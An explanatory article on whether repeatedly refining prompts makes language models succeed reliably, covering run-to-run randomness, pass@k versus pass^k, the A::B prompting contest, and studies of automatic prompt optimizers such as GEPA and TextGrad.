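# Can Repeated Prompt Refinement Make a Language Model Succeed Reliably?

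## What does it mean to push a model to success by refining its prompt?

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text piece by piece. When the answer is wrong, people commonly change the prompt and run the model again until it succeeds, a practice called prompt refinement. This takes little effort, requires no access to the model's inner workings, and often turns a failure into a success. But someone who stops at the first good answer has learned only that the model can do the task, and it may still fail regularly.

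The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including both the standing instructions a developer writes once (the system prompt) and the particular case to solve. A run is one attempt by one model at one task with one prompt. The success rate is the probability that a run succeeds, which can only be estimated from observed runs. Fifteen successes in twenty runs suggest a rate near 75 percent, but a model with a rate of 60 or 85 percent could easily produce the same count.

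### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the tokens drawn so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. Two runs of one prompt may therefore differ. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on generated computer code, notes that the difference may be a renamed variable or an entirely different algorithm. Small differences grow because each token affects the probabilities of the ones after it. For example, an answer that happens to open with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for yes.

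A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at T = 1, they have 94 and 6 percent at T = 0.5, and 67 and 33 percent at T = 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always yields the same answer.

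Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains the largest cause. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the hardware splits up long sums. Because computers round as they add, adding numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks. Engineers can remove this effect with arithmetic routines that ignore batch size, but users of an ordinary service can't choose to use them.

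Random variation between runs is large enough to affect published results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) on a standard set of software bugs. A score from a single run per bug varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and some of the variation remained at temperature 0. A two-point rise after a prompt edit may therefore be only noise.

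Making a model deterministic would not guarantee reliability either. Its success rate on each exact prompt would be 0 or 100 percent, and where the rate was 0, it would return the same wrong answer every time. We still would not know whether it would succeed on a new case or with different wording.

### The phrase that made the practice famous

Prompt refinement became a common habit with GPT-3, the model family OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability*, a guide from that period, opens with a user whose task has just failed and warns against concluding too quickly that the model lacks the ability. In its example, a juggler has 16 balls, half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked directly how many blue golf balls there are, the model answered 8. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote out the intermediate quantities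 and reached the correct answer, 4.

The guide reports that this phrase raised GPT-3's score on a set of math problems from 18 to 79 percent. The figures come from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which gives 17.7 and 78.7 percent on the MultiArith set. On GSM8K, a harder set of school math problems, the phrase raised the score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. A plausible explanation is that each intermediate result the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token, so it no longer has to produce the final number all at once.

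Wording mattered a great deal when Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. The shorter "Let's think" reached only 57.5 percent, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 percent, about the same as no phrase. People probably learned from results like these to keep rewriting their prompts.

Kojima and colleagues always used the model's most probable next token, so 78.7 percent is the share of problems the model solved in one deterministic pass, not the rate at which it would solve any given problem over repeated attempts. Even with the best of the sixteen phrases, roughly a fifth of the problems stayed unsolved.

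The trick brought no gain on common-sense questions from the start, and it soon became outdated. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) tested it on GPT-4 with tasks that compared the model's ratings with people's. In one experiment, GPT-4 sometimes ignored the phrase or gave its reasons after the score. A firmer instruction made it give the reasons first, but its ratings still agreed with people's less than they did without any such prompt.

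Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, whether or not the prompt mentions steps. Adding the phrase is unlikely to produce a sixty-point gain in those models, because they already reason this way without it. Finding out how much it still helps would require testing them directly, since the GPT-4 result comes from a model that was not trained that way.

### Editing, correcting and automating

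People use "refining the prompt" for three activities that work differently. One is to edit the prompt and start afresh. The model then receives only the new prompt, which contains nothing about the earlier failure unless the person adds it. In a strong early example, *GPT is becoming a Turing machine* (Jojic, Wang and Jojic, 2023) uses a long prompt that works through one logic puzzle in a rigid, repetitive format, spelling out each check and each swap. With this prompt, the share of such puzzles that GPT-3 family models solved rose from 32 percent to 76 percent.

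Correcting the model within one conversation differs from trying a revised prompt in a new one, though the two look similar to the user. When the user types "that's wrong, try again" in the same conversation, the model receives the whole exchange so far, including the wrong answer and the complaint. Each attempt depends on the text of the earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent.

The last option is to let a program rewrite the prompt. A prompt optimizer generates variants, usually with a language model, tests each on cases with known answers, and keeps the best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an early optimizer that searched for an improvement on "Let's think step by step." It found a longer sentence that adds a reason for working in steps, "to be sure we have the right answer," and raised the MultiArith score from 78.7 to 82.0 percent.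 The search costs money because every variant needs many runs. *The search for the perfect prompt*, a 2024 blog post, mentions one person who did this work full time, spending about $1,000 a month.

A reader of that post asked why anyone would tune a prompt until it produces an answer they already know. The replies give two reasons. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, so a person can keep adjusting the prompt until a correct answer appears, and one success is enough. More often, the person wants instructions that will work for many later cases and uses the known answers only for practice. Success then depends on how the prompt performs on runs nobody has seen yet.

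### One success, most runs, every run

That difference has a standard notation. Suppose runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

because the only way to miss is to fail *k* times. The chance that all *k* runs succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

For the same model and prompt, with *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, pass@k is 97 percent and pass^k is 3 percent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one good result is enough and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time. In its example, an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of runs succeeds three times in a row only 42 percent of the time. Even at a success rate of 99 percent, the probability of a hundred consecutive successes is about 37 percent.

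Someone who rewrites a prompt until it works may succeed by chance. If a model succeeds at a task 50 percent of the time and the edits have no effect, that person will almost certainly see a success within five attempts, and will probably credit the last edit.

The best settings for getting at least one success in many attempts can differ from the best settings for succeeding on a single try. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used pass@k to score OpenAI's Codex models on programming problems, found that the best temperature for one of the smaller models was 0.2 when it had one attempt and 0.8 when only one of a hundred attempts had to succeed. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when a checker can pick out one that works.

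Pushing a model to success can mean getting a correct answer once, on most runs, or on every run. Success on most runs is enough for someone who asks several times and takes the most common answer. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of goal matters. They asked GPT-4o, a model without built-in reasoning, 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, 100 times each at temperature 0. When passing a question required at least 51 correct runs out of 100, GPT-4o scored 22 percentage points above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The margin fell to 11 points when passing required 90 correct runs, and to 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when it required all 100.

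That last comparison overstates how well guessing would do. The 25 percent figure applies to a guesser who picks one option per question and repeats it on every run. Someone who guessed afresh on each run would almost never be right 100 times out of 100. So the result means that on many questions, GPT-4o was usually right but sometimes wrong, not that it did no better than random guessing.

To estimate these quantities from a test, it is tempting to take the observed share of successes and raise it to the power *k*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this overstates pass^k on average: chance fluctuations upward add more to a power than equal fluctuations downward take away. The unbiased method counts how many groups of *k* runs, out of all the groups one could form from the *n* observed runs, consist entirely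 of successes. With *c* successes the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Eight successes in ten runs give 56/120, or 47 percent, for three in a row, where cubing 0.8 would have given 51.

### What an average hides

A test result is usually one number, the mean over many tasks. Two sets of ten tasks can each have a mean success rate of 90 percent even if the model behaves very differently on them.

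| | Ten tasks at 90% each | Nine tasks at 100%, one at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Mean pass@10 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Mean pass^10 | 35% | 90% |

In the left column, the model can do every task, but any task may fail on any run. In the right column, it always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at one. Retrying fixes the failures on the left if somebody can recognize a correct answer. It doesn't help with the failing task on the right, which needs a different prompt, if any prompt will work. Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass^k has to be calculated for each task separately and then averaged. Raising the overall mean of 0.9 to the tenth power gives 35 percent for both columns, which is correct only for the left one.

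Real tests fall somewhere between the two columns. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and a program then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. GPT-4o, now an old model but the best one tested in the paper, succeeded on about 61 percent of single runs in the retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight runs in fewer than 25 percent of them. If every task had the same 61 percent success rate, the agent would have succeeded on all eight runs only about 2 percent of the time. The measured rate is far higher, so the successes must have been concentrated in tasks that the agent nearly always solved, while it often failed at others. Anyone refining that agent's prompt would have to start with the success rate of each task, because the 61 percent average doesn't show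 which tasks needed work.

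## How far can people get by rewriting a prompt by hand?

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted a small puzzle on Twitter and claimed that GPTs would never solve it. By GPTs he meant models built on the transformer, the 2017 design behind most large language models. He then offered $10,000 for a prompt that proved him wrong, and a contestant produced one within days. People also discussed their failed entries in public, so the contest shows fairly well what rewriting by hand can achieve and where it stops helping.

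### The A::B puzzle

Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, built the puzzle from four symbols: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. He calls them tokens, but a model may read one symbol as several of its own tokens. The solver starts with a row of symbols, looks for two neighbors whose # signs face each other, and rewrites them by one of four rules:

- `A# #A` vanish.
- `B# #B` vanish.
- `A# #B` becomes `#B A#`.
- `B# #A` becomes `#A B#`.

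The work ends when no # signs face each other. A row of seven symbols might take five steps:

| Step | Rewrite | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | `A# A# B# #A B# #B #A` |
| 1 | `B# #B` vanish | `A# A# B# #A #A` |
| 2 | `B# #A` becomes `#A B#` | `A# A# #A B# #A` |
| 3 | `A# #A` vanish | `A# B# #A` |
| 4 | `B# #A` becomes `#A B#` | `A# #A B#` |
| 5 | `A# #A` vanish | `B#` |

In effect, symbols with the # on the right move right and the others move left. When two symbols meet, they cancel if their letters match and pass each other if they don't. No symbol can belong to two facing pairs at once, so every order of rewriting gives the same answer in the same number of steps. The solver therefore needs no insight and only has to find a facing pair, apply the correct rule, copy the rest of the row accurately, and repeat.

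Taelin's first post used a seven-symbol example and took the models' failures as proof that GPTs can't reason outside their training data. He soon conceded that he was wrong about that length. There are only 16,384 seven-symbol rows, few enough for a long prompt to list all the answers. He set the contest at twelve symbols, which allow about 16.8 million rows. The worst case, six `A#` followed by six `#B`, takes 36 steps because each symbol on the left has to pass each one on the right. By his count, the average row takes about 6.

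Taelin set generous terms in *A::B Prompting Challenge*. The prompt could hold anything up to 8,000 tokens, including worked examples and program code, as long as nobody ran the code. The model had to reach the answer in a single reply of up to 32,000 tokens, without tools or training on the puzzle. Taelin would test each prompt on random rows needing between 0 and 24 steps, and 45 correct answers out of 50 would win. That score is compatible with a true success rate of about 78 to 97 percent. People could enter as many prompts as they liked. They posted a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which hid the prompt from rivals but let them prove later when they had written it.

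Taelin still held that the transformer's design made the problem intractable "no matter how much you scale them". But he didn't rule out losing the money, and said he had chosen twelve symbols to make a solution possible. According to Smol AI's newsletter report *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models succeeded about 10 percent of the time at first, and contestants passed 90 percent within 48 hours. Taelin declared the challenge beaten and credited the winning prompt to Bob, who posts as futuristfrog.

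The models did not change in those two days. The early 10 percent resulted from the prompts people had tried so far, though Taelin had attributed it to the models.

### What the contestants wrote

A contestant called choltha posted a prompt for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. It begins with an instruction not to chat, then describes a routine: go through the row two elements at a time, apply a rule to every pair, which may leave the pair unchanged, and write out the new row before starting again. The routine has an advantage over the original wording, which leaves the model to search the whole row for the next pair that needs rewriting. The routine fixes the order of the pairs, so the model only has to work out what happens to each one. The rigid puzzle-solving format that Jojic and colleagues gave to GPT-3 relied on much the same idea.

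Prompts of this kind are long. Choltha also won a second prize of $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 test rows, with an entry that he said was essentially the work of another contestant, aniemerg. Over the twelve rows, Claude read 108,128 tokens, or about 9,000 for each row of twelve symbols, and wrote 15,211. The total cost was $2.76. A trader on a prediction market about the puzzle called the solution that worked on Opus "comically long and verbose" for such a simple problem.

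Other people tried to make the symbols easier to read. `A#` and `#A` contain the same characters, and a model may split them in awkward places. One trader on that market replaced the four symbols with the letters A, B, C and D and added some instructions. GPT-4 then made one mistake, at the second step, and ended with one symbol too many. A GPT-4 entry that solved 11 of 12 rows apparently used a similar substitution. Choltha had also tried one on the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, but it didn't work.

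After the deadline, a commenter named mateon1 spent ten minutes on a different approach. His prompt tells the model to act as a computer terminal running a short program, which prints every step with the chosen pair in brackets. The prompt failed on two versions of Mixtral, a family of open models. The models followed the format but rewrote pairs that no rule covers, such as `A# A#`, or `#A B#`, where the # signs face away from each other. He thought a similar prompt could work on a stronger model, though he hadn't tried one.

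Some contestants also asked the model for help. Reshetnikov (2024) published a text in which Claude 3 Opus lists reasons why it kept failing and ways to improve the prompt. The text is poor evidence about the causes, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without any access to what went wrong. It does make one sound suggestion, which is to check that a row that starts with an odd number of symbols also ends with an odd number. This must hold because each rule removes two symbols or none. The check would have caught the GPT-4 answer with one symbol too many, but it would miss any mistake that leaves the count odd, such as applying the wrong swap.

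### Where the rewriting stalled

The choice of model limited what a prompt could do. Choltha spent much of the contest trying to make Sonnet work because it cost less than Opus. Sonnet solved some rows, but no change to the prompt brought it to 10 out of 12. A slightly modified version of aniemerg's prompt worked on Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, apparently on an early try, and cost less than Sonnet. Switching models was the quicker solution, though someone who had seen only the Sonnet runs might have concluded that the prompt needed more work.

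Some failures had nothing to do with reasoning. One entry solved 8 of 12 rows, got one wrong, and didn't finish the other three because its model could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply. More instructions about the rules wouldn't have helped with those three, but a more compact way of writing the steps might have.

Another contestant tried his prompt in ChatGPT on a row in which no # signs faced each other, so the correct answer was to leave the row unchanged. ChatGPT answered correctly, and he thought the prompt worked. When he tried a harder row, ChatGPT solved it by running a program, which was against the rules. Neither result showed whether his prompt could make the model carry out the steps by itself, and the prompt failed on the official test program.

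The contest also gave no extra reward for accuracy above 90 percent. Once a prompt produced 45 correct answers out of 50, its author had no reason to keep working on the remaining failures, so we can't tell from the record whether another week of work would have removed them.

Taelin argued that even if he lost, GPTs would still fail on longer rows. A row of twenty symbols can take 100 steps, and a mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. He predicted that no GPT would ever handle such rows without running code, while a careful person could do so almost every time. For comparison, he cited the Mathematical Tables Project, an American project of the 1930s and 1940s that employed people to calculate by hand. He said its workers multiplied twenty-digit numbers with over 99 percent success.

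The contest's results can't settle that prediction, because its models came before the ones that developers train to reason at length. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, the prediction market mentioned above, proposed a stricter test of a later model. The rows would have at least twenty symbols, the model could use no outside tools, and only the row in Taelin's original prompt could change. Traders forecast a 79 percent chance of success. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the model would have to work out a dependable procedure from four rules and one example, whereas in April 2024 people had worked out the procedure and written it into the prompt.

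### Multiplying six-digit numbers

A year before Taelin's challenge, a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, asked for the shortest prompt that would make GPT-4 multiply six-digit numbers with over 75 percent accuracy. The puzzle behind it was that GPT-4 could describe multiplication methods very well and could reliably multiply two-digit numbers, yet didn't put the two together. One of those methods is Karatsuba's, which splits each number into halves, *x* = 1000*a* + *b* and *y* = 1000*c* + *d*, and then uses

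$$xy = 10^6\,ac + 10^3\big[(a+b)(c+d)-ac-bd\big] + bd.$$

This method takes three smaller multiplications (*ac*, *bd* and the product of the two sums) instead of the usual four, and the smaller numbers can be split again the same way. The method taught in school needs 36 single-digit products and then a long addition. Both methods break the task into steps the model can already do, and the prompt has to make the model write out every step.

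The replies show how sensitive the results were to wording. One prompt seemed to work, but a shortened version failed. Another reader never got the post's own prompt to work on Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, but wrote one about half as long that worked "most of the time". Most of these reports are based on a few attempts, but checking whether a prompt meets a 75 percent target requires counting correct answers over many multiplications.

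One critic compared the exercise to eating soup with a fork when it would make more sense to build a spoon. He argued that GPT-4's training gives it no reason to develop an internal method for multiplication, so later versions would approach perfect accuracy without reaching it. The reply was that people have no built-in method either, and still multiply accurately with pencil and paper. Both points seem partly right. Writing out the steps makes the model far more accurate, but a calculator is the better choice for anyone who needs the correct product every time.

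A model only has to find a correct mathematical proof once, so a small change in the prompt can help a lot. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The article credits a prompt that told the model not to give up. The result doesn't show how often that prompt would produce a proof, or whether the model would have found one without the encouragement.

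### Measuring what rewriting adds

Contests show what the best of many entrants achieved. Measuring what ordinary people gain from rewriting requires giving many of them the same task and comparing groups. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, but only with models that generate images, so their results may not carry over to text.

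Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to the newer DALL-E 3, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had, and the models kept no memory of earlier attempts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The final sample had 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

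Jahani and colleagues scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target, which kept one lucky image from making a weak prompt look good. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small difference equal to about a fifth of the usual spread between scores.

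The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows average scores relative to the average for DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | baseline | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (could be chance) | +0.0164 |

Running the old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about 51 percent of the improvement. Roughly 48 percent came from how people changed their prompts while working with DALL-E 3. Those prompts were 24 percent longer on average, and the difference in length grew over the ten attempts. The same longer prompts did not clearly help on DALL-E 2. Extra detail seems to help only when the model is good enough to follow it, which fits choltha's experience with Sonnet and Opus.

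The "half" figure is a share of the gain from a better model, so it doesn't measure how much a person improves between the first prompt and the tenth. DALL-E 3 users were ahead from the first attempt, and that early lead must have come from the model, because nobody had yet seen an image to learn from. They kept the lead through the tenth prompt. The estimate of the prompts' share is also less certain than the estimate of the model's. The experiment measured similarity and set no threshold for success, so it contains no success rate.

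Jahani and colleagues also describe refinement with a simple formula. If *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort spent on the prompt, the quality of the result is

$$Q = 1-e^{-\theta s x}.$$

Each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall, so quality approaches 1 without reaching it. If a unit of effort is worthwhile only when it raises quality by at least *k*, then on this account a sensible person stops before reaching perfection, even though more edits would still help a little. They stop at a quality of 1 − *k*/(*θs*), which is 0.98 when *θs* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.01.

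Jahani and colleagues take the formula, which is only an illustration, to mean that people put more effort into their prompts when the model improves. That follows only if effort is burdensome, with *k* above about 37 percent of *θs*. They assume that effort is a small burden, in which case the formula implies that people put in less effort with a better model. Their participants instead wrote longer prompts. The diminishing returns are plausible, but the experiment's results are better evidence than the formula.

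A second experiment, with 1,857 people, replaced the target image with a short brief for a logo. A language model ranked the logos by comparing them in pairs, because human judges often disagreed. This time the better model accounted for about 93 percent of the improvement and the changed prompts for 7 percent, a share too small to distinguish from zero. Rewriting apparently helps more when there is a definite target. Puzzles and calculations have one, so in that respect they are closer to the image task than to the logo task.

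The hidden GPT-4 step did the most harm where precision mattered. In the image task, it reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58 percent, often by adding details unrelated to the target. In the logo task, it made no clear difference. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without access to the target image or the scores, so it could not check whether its changes helped.

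## How do automatic prompt optimizers work, and when do they help?

A prompt optimizer scores its rewrites on cases with known answers, which gives it feedback that GPT-4 lacked in the image experiment. Some optimizers have produced large gains this way, while others have ended with a prompt no better than the original.

### The common loop

A simple example of the loop comes from Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. Their optimizer works as follows:

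1. Run the current prompt on a set of training cases.
2. Collect the cases the model got wrong.
3. Give a language model the prompt and the failures, and instruct it to analyze them and write revised prompts.
4. Score the revisions on separate validation cases.
5. Keep the best one and return to step 1.

Krazius and colleagues stopped after three rounds and tested the final prompt on 200 cases per task that the program had not used while refining it. Such held-out cases are needed to detect overfitting, which is improvement on the cases used for refinement that doesn't carry over to new ones.

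A writer model proposes prompts, and a task model answers the cases. One model can fill both roles. A search here means the whole process from the starting prompt to the final one.

If *f*(*x*; *π*) is the task model's answer to case *x* under prompt *π*, and *μ* scores that answer between 0 and 1, the optimizer looks for

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mu(f(x;\pi))\big].$$

This formula is an average over cases. A revision that fixes ten cases and breaks three others raises the average, so an optimizer will usually keep it. The formula has no term that rewards succeeding on the same case every time.

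### Where the new prompts come from

Optimizers differ mainly in how they produce candidate prompts. APE, the early program that lengthened "Let's think step by step", has a model write many instructions, scores them, and keeps the best. This approach, called generate-and-rank, doesn't require analyzing failures. A bad candidate doesn't affect later ones, because they don't build on it.

ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024) borrow their central idea from the training of neural networks. There, a gradient is a list of numbers that indicates how to change each of the network's internal settings to reduce the error. These optimizers replace the numbers with written advice. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, break the method into three requests to a language model:

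- How should this answer change to get a better evaluation?
- How should the prompt change so that the answer improves in that way?
- Rewrite the prompt according to this advice.

If *ŷ* is the answer, *θ* the prompt and *L* the evaluation, the first two requests imitate the chain rule of calculus,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y},$$

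and the last imitates a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The analogy is loose, since nobody can subtract a piece of advice from a prompt, and no number sets the size of the step.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), also has a model read failures, but it keeps a population of prompts. It picks a prompt from the population, runs it on a few training cases, and gives the writer model the full record of each attempt, including the task model's reasoning and any text the scoring program produced, such as a compiler error. The writer model then proposes a revision. If the revision scores better on the same cases, GEPA tests it on all the validation cases and adds it to the population.

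An optimizer's results depend heavily on which prompt it revises next. Suppose prompt A solves validation cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only case 1. An optimizer that always revises the best prompt would keep working on A and might never find what lets B solve case 4. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every case and better on some. It then picks A or B at random, weighted by the number of cases on which each has the best score, so A has a 60 percent chance and B has 40.

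Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 points for keeping the best four.

### The strongest case for optimizers

GEPA's results are the best evidence that the loop can work. The table shows scores out of 100 on held-out questions for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The last column shows its scores with prompts that GEPA refined on a different model, Qwen3 8B, and that the researchers reused without changes.

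| Task | Starting prompt | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA, refined on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench (exact rules for the output) | 47.8 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 46.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 78.6 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
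| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained an average of 9.6 points with an average budget of about 3,900 runs per task, while reinforcement learning gained 3.7 points using 24,000 runs per task. On AIME, however, reinforcement learning scored 38 and GEPA scored 32.

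HotpotQA accounts for more than two fifths of GEPA's average gain on GPT-4.1 Mini. The system being optimized searches for documents, summarizes what it found, and then has the model write a second search query. The starting prompt for that query was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It didn't explain what the second search was for. GEPA's version explains that the query should find what the first search missed. In its example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the query should name the region.

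GEPA found this useful information without a person's help. But a careful person might have written much of it at the start, and none of the comparisons includes a prompt written that way. The 31-point gain on HotpotQA reflects how much the starting prompt left out as well as how good the optimizer is.

Even the best average score is about two-thirds of the maximum. On AIME, the ten-point gain is equivalent to solving three more of the exam's 30 problems.

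### When the search finds nothing

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six optimizers with the same limit of about 100 candidate prompts per search. The six were APE; OPRO, in which the writer uses the scores of earlier prompts; EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, which mutate and combine prompts; a method in the style of the DSPy toolkit; and their own method, PROSE. The six did not include TextGrad or GEPA.

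The researchers tested each optimizer on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model they class as mid-tier. They gave it 20 training questions and scored its final prompt on 100 held-out ones. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 searches. In 49 percent of the searches, the final prompt scored lower than the unoptimized one.

| Task | Unoptimized prompt | Average of six optimizers | Best optimizer |
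|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum (summaries) | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The 49 percent of searches that ended below their starting score combines different results across tasks, even though it is close to the half expected by chance from a useless search. On HelpSteer2, all six optimizers beat the unoptimized prompt on average, by up to 6.8 points. If every HelpSteer2 search succeeded, about 65 percent of the searches on the other three tasks ended below their starting score. Average losses on those tasks were less than one point, so the optimizers mostly wasted effort there and did little harm.

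Zhang and colleagues explain the exception with a pattern they call "can but doesn't". HelpSteer2 requires the model to judge an answer against a rubric and return the result in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can do this, but by default it writes ordinary prose. All the optimizers that reached 74 points independently arrived at the same structure. The other three tasks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well, so a new prompt could improve little. The juggling problem in OpenAI's old guide fits the same pattern, because GPT-3 could work in steps but didn't unless the prompt called for it.

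Methods that revise prompts over several rounds also overfit, scoring up to 5.6 points higher on their 20 training questions than on the test. APE, which doesn't build on earlier candidates, showed no such gap.

Since most searches found nothing, Zhang and colleagues propose running a cheap "headroom test" first. The user generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts and scores them on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate beats the current prompt by more than 2 points, a full search is probably worthwhile. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. It correctly separated HelpSteer2, the only success, from the other three tasks, but the researchers derived the rule from those same four tasks. The best of 20 candidates may also pass the threshold by luck. The test is cheap enough to be worth running, but its 2-point threshold needs checking on other tasks.

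The researchers acknowledge two further limits. They used mid-tier models, and 20 training questions may be too few for optimizers that work in rounds. They argue that most practitioners have about 20. That is a reasonable defense of the study's practical relevance, but the study doesn't show how the same optimizers would perform with 200 questions.

Krazius and colleagues found no benefit from prompt optimization, even with more training data. They gave their optimizer 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for training and half for validation, on six tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Average accuracy was 74.5 percent with the base prompt and between 74.0 and 74.3 percent after optimization. Adding solved examples to the prompt worked better, reaching 78.3 percent when the system picked the five most similar to each question. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompt revisions, and a stronger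 model might have written better ones.

### Telling a better prompt from a lucky one

An optimizer can keep the better prompt only if the difference between two prompts is larger than the random variation in their scores. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the two quantities. Take *N* prompts and one question, and suppose prompt *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. After *M* runs of each prompt, the expected variance of the observed success rates is the sum of two terms,

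$$V_{\text{chance}} = \frac{N-1}{M N^{2}}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{prompts}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar p)^2,$$

where *p̄* is the average success rate. The chance term comes from random variation between runs, and the other from real differences between the prompts. Suppose one prompt succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent. With a single run of each, the chance term is 0.1225 and the real difference contributes 0.0025. It takes 49 runs of each prompt before the two terms are equal. Most people who compare prompts by hand run each version far fewer times than that.

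Gao and colleagues measured both the real differences between prompts and the chance variation in scores, using Qwen3-4B, another small open model. On instructions with exact output rules, like those in IFBench, the real differences were large, and a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with the others. On AIME problems, chance variation was larger than the real differences. Different prompts also worked better on different problems, so adding problems to the training set made the prompts' average scores more alike.

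The search results were consistent with these measurements. GEPA raised the model's IFBench score from 35.0 to 39.1 percent, but its AIME 2025 score barely changed, going from 47.0 to 46.9 percent. The prompt GEPA produced for AIME included advice about one kind of geometry problem, apparently copied from a training question. Agrawal and colleagues reported a ten-point gain on AIME, but they used other models, so both results may be correct.

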